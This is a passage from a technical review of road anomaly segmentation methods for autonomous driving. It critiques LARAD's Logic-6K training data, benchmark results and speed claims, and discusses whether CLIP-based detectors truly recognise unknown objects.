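Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, object that such chains of models are slow and still rely on appearance. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and dangerous in the lane, but looks the same in both places. Training on pasted COCO objects makes a network detect foreign textures, and CLIP can recognise a cone without determining whether it belongs where it is.

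Mu and colleagues create training data for LARAD by cutting background objects out of Cityscapes images, placing them on the road and removing implausible results by hand. The resulting set, Logic-6K, has over 6,000 images in which the unusual object has the same lighting and texture as the rest of the scene.

The network builds on the encoder-only mask transformer of Kerssies and colleagues, with a DINOv2 backbone, and keeps the original segmenter frozen. It works in four steps:

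1. It computes the Mask2Anomaly score, 1 − max_k L_k(x), and marks every image patch with a score above 0.1 as suspicious.
2. A graph attention module, which exchanges information between nearby patches, adds the surroundings to each patch's features.
3. A new set of queries attends only to the suspicious patches.
4. These queries produce masks for the anomalies.

LARAD reaches an AP of 96.6 and an FPR95 of 2.5 on the SMIYC anomaly track, and 94.1 and 4.0 on Road Anomaly. Removing the graph attention lowers AP on Road Anomaly to 92.3, and removing Logic-6K instead lowers it to 92.1. Mu and colleagues did not add an equal number of ordinary pasted images for comparison, so the 2-point gain from Logic-6K may partly reflect more training data.

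These results do not test the main claim, because most objects in these two test sets look unfamiliar. By definition, SMIYC even excludes known objects in the wrong place. A direct test would place the same cone on the pavement and in the lane and compare the two scores.

The design may also miss anomalous objects that clearly belong to a known class. If the segmenter gives a fallen pole a class score of 0.95 for "pole", its anomaly score is 0.05 and the new queries never attend to it. Logic-6K may not help much with this, because Mu and colleagues' example of a suitable object is the Cityscapes label "static", which is outside the 19 known classes.

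On Lost and Found, LARAD has an AP of 77.8 and an FPR95 of 11.6. Mu and colleagues attribute this weak result to reliance on layout, which they say reduces sensitivity to tiny, isolated obstacles. Yet layout should be especially useful for detecting a box in the middle of an empty lane. In the failures they show, the network flags a carriage and distant mountains because neither their appearance nor their position occurred in training.

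The criticism of speed has better support. On the same type of graphics card, RbA takes 0.18 seconds per image alone and 0.37 seconds with the refinement from *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds, though on a different card. Its speed cannot come entirely from avoiding a chain of models, because RbA alone is not a chain either. Timings also vary between papers. Zeng and Tomite measured RbA at 11.1 frames per second, about twice the speed that Mu and colleagues list.

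On Road Anomaly, LARAD outperforms the version of OoDDINO that Mu and colleagues list, which is built on RPL and has an AP of 87.1. But the version built on RbA has an AP of 95.2 and an FPR95 of 2.1, both better than LARAD's.

### Unknown objects or a longer list of known ones

CLIP's training data almost certainly included many pictures of deer and tractors, which raises the question of whether these methods still detect unknown objects. The class prompts contain only the 19 known names, so no method here detects a deer by using "deer" as a prompt. But CLIP's image features can separate a deer from a person because the model has learned what both look like.

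UEM's backbone comparison suggests that this familiarity matters. UEM reaches 87.8 AP on Road Anomaly with CLIP features and 65.4 with Swin-B, even though its mean IoU on the known classes is 3.8 points lower with CLIP. Nayal and colleagues attribute the higher AP to the larger and more diverse pre-training of CLIP and DINOv2.

However, a model that is familiar with an object may still fail to reject it when its name is missing from the model's list of classes. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six vision-language classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, classifying each photograph once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct one. In the second case every available answer is wrong, so a good model should be unsure.

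At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the model. CLIP's best value was 46%, compared with 38% if every answer were accepted. Open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever classes the user names, did worse on COCO, at 6% to 22%. ImageNet is a hard case because removing one breed of dog leaves many similar breeds on the list. A deer is easier to tell from the 19 street classes. The experiment still shows that broad training alone does not solve the problem.

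Adding "deer", "tractor" and thousands of other names to the class list would turn the task into ordinary recognition, and the list would still leave out debris that has no common name. Miller and colleagues found that simply lengthening the list lowered accuracy and made rejection worse.

Detecting a deer counts as success under SMIYC's definition even if the encoder has seen deer before, and for a vehicle the prior exposure hardly matters. But it makes results on the benchmarks' animals and boats little help in predicting how these methods will handle rarer things, such as a twisted piece of machinery. Grouping the test objects by how often they occur in the pre-training data would show whether detection gets worse as objects become rarer.
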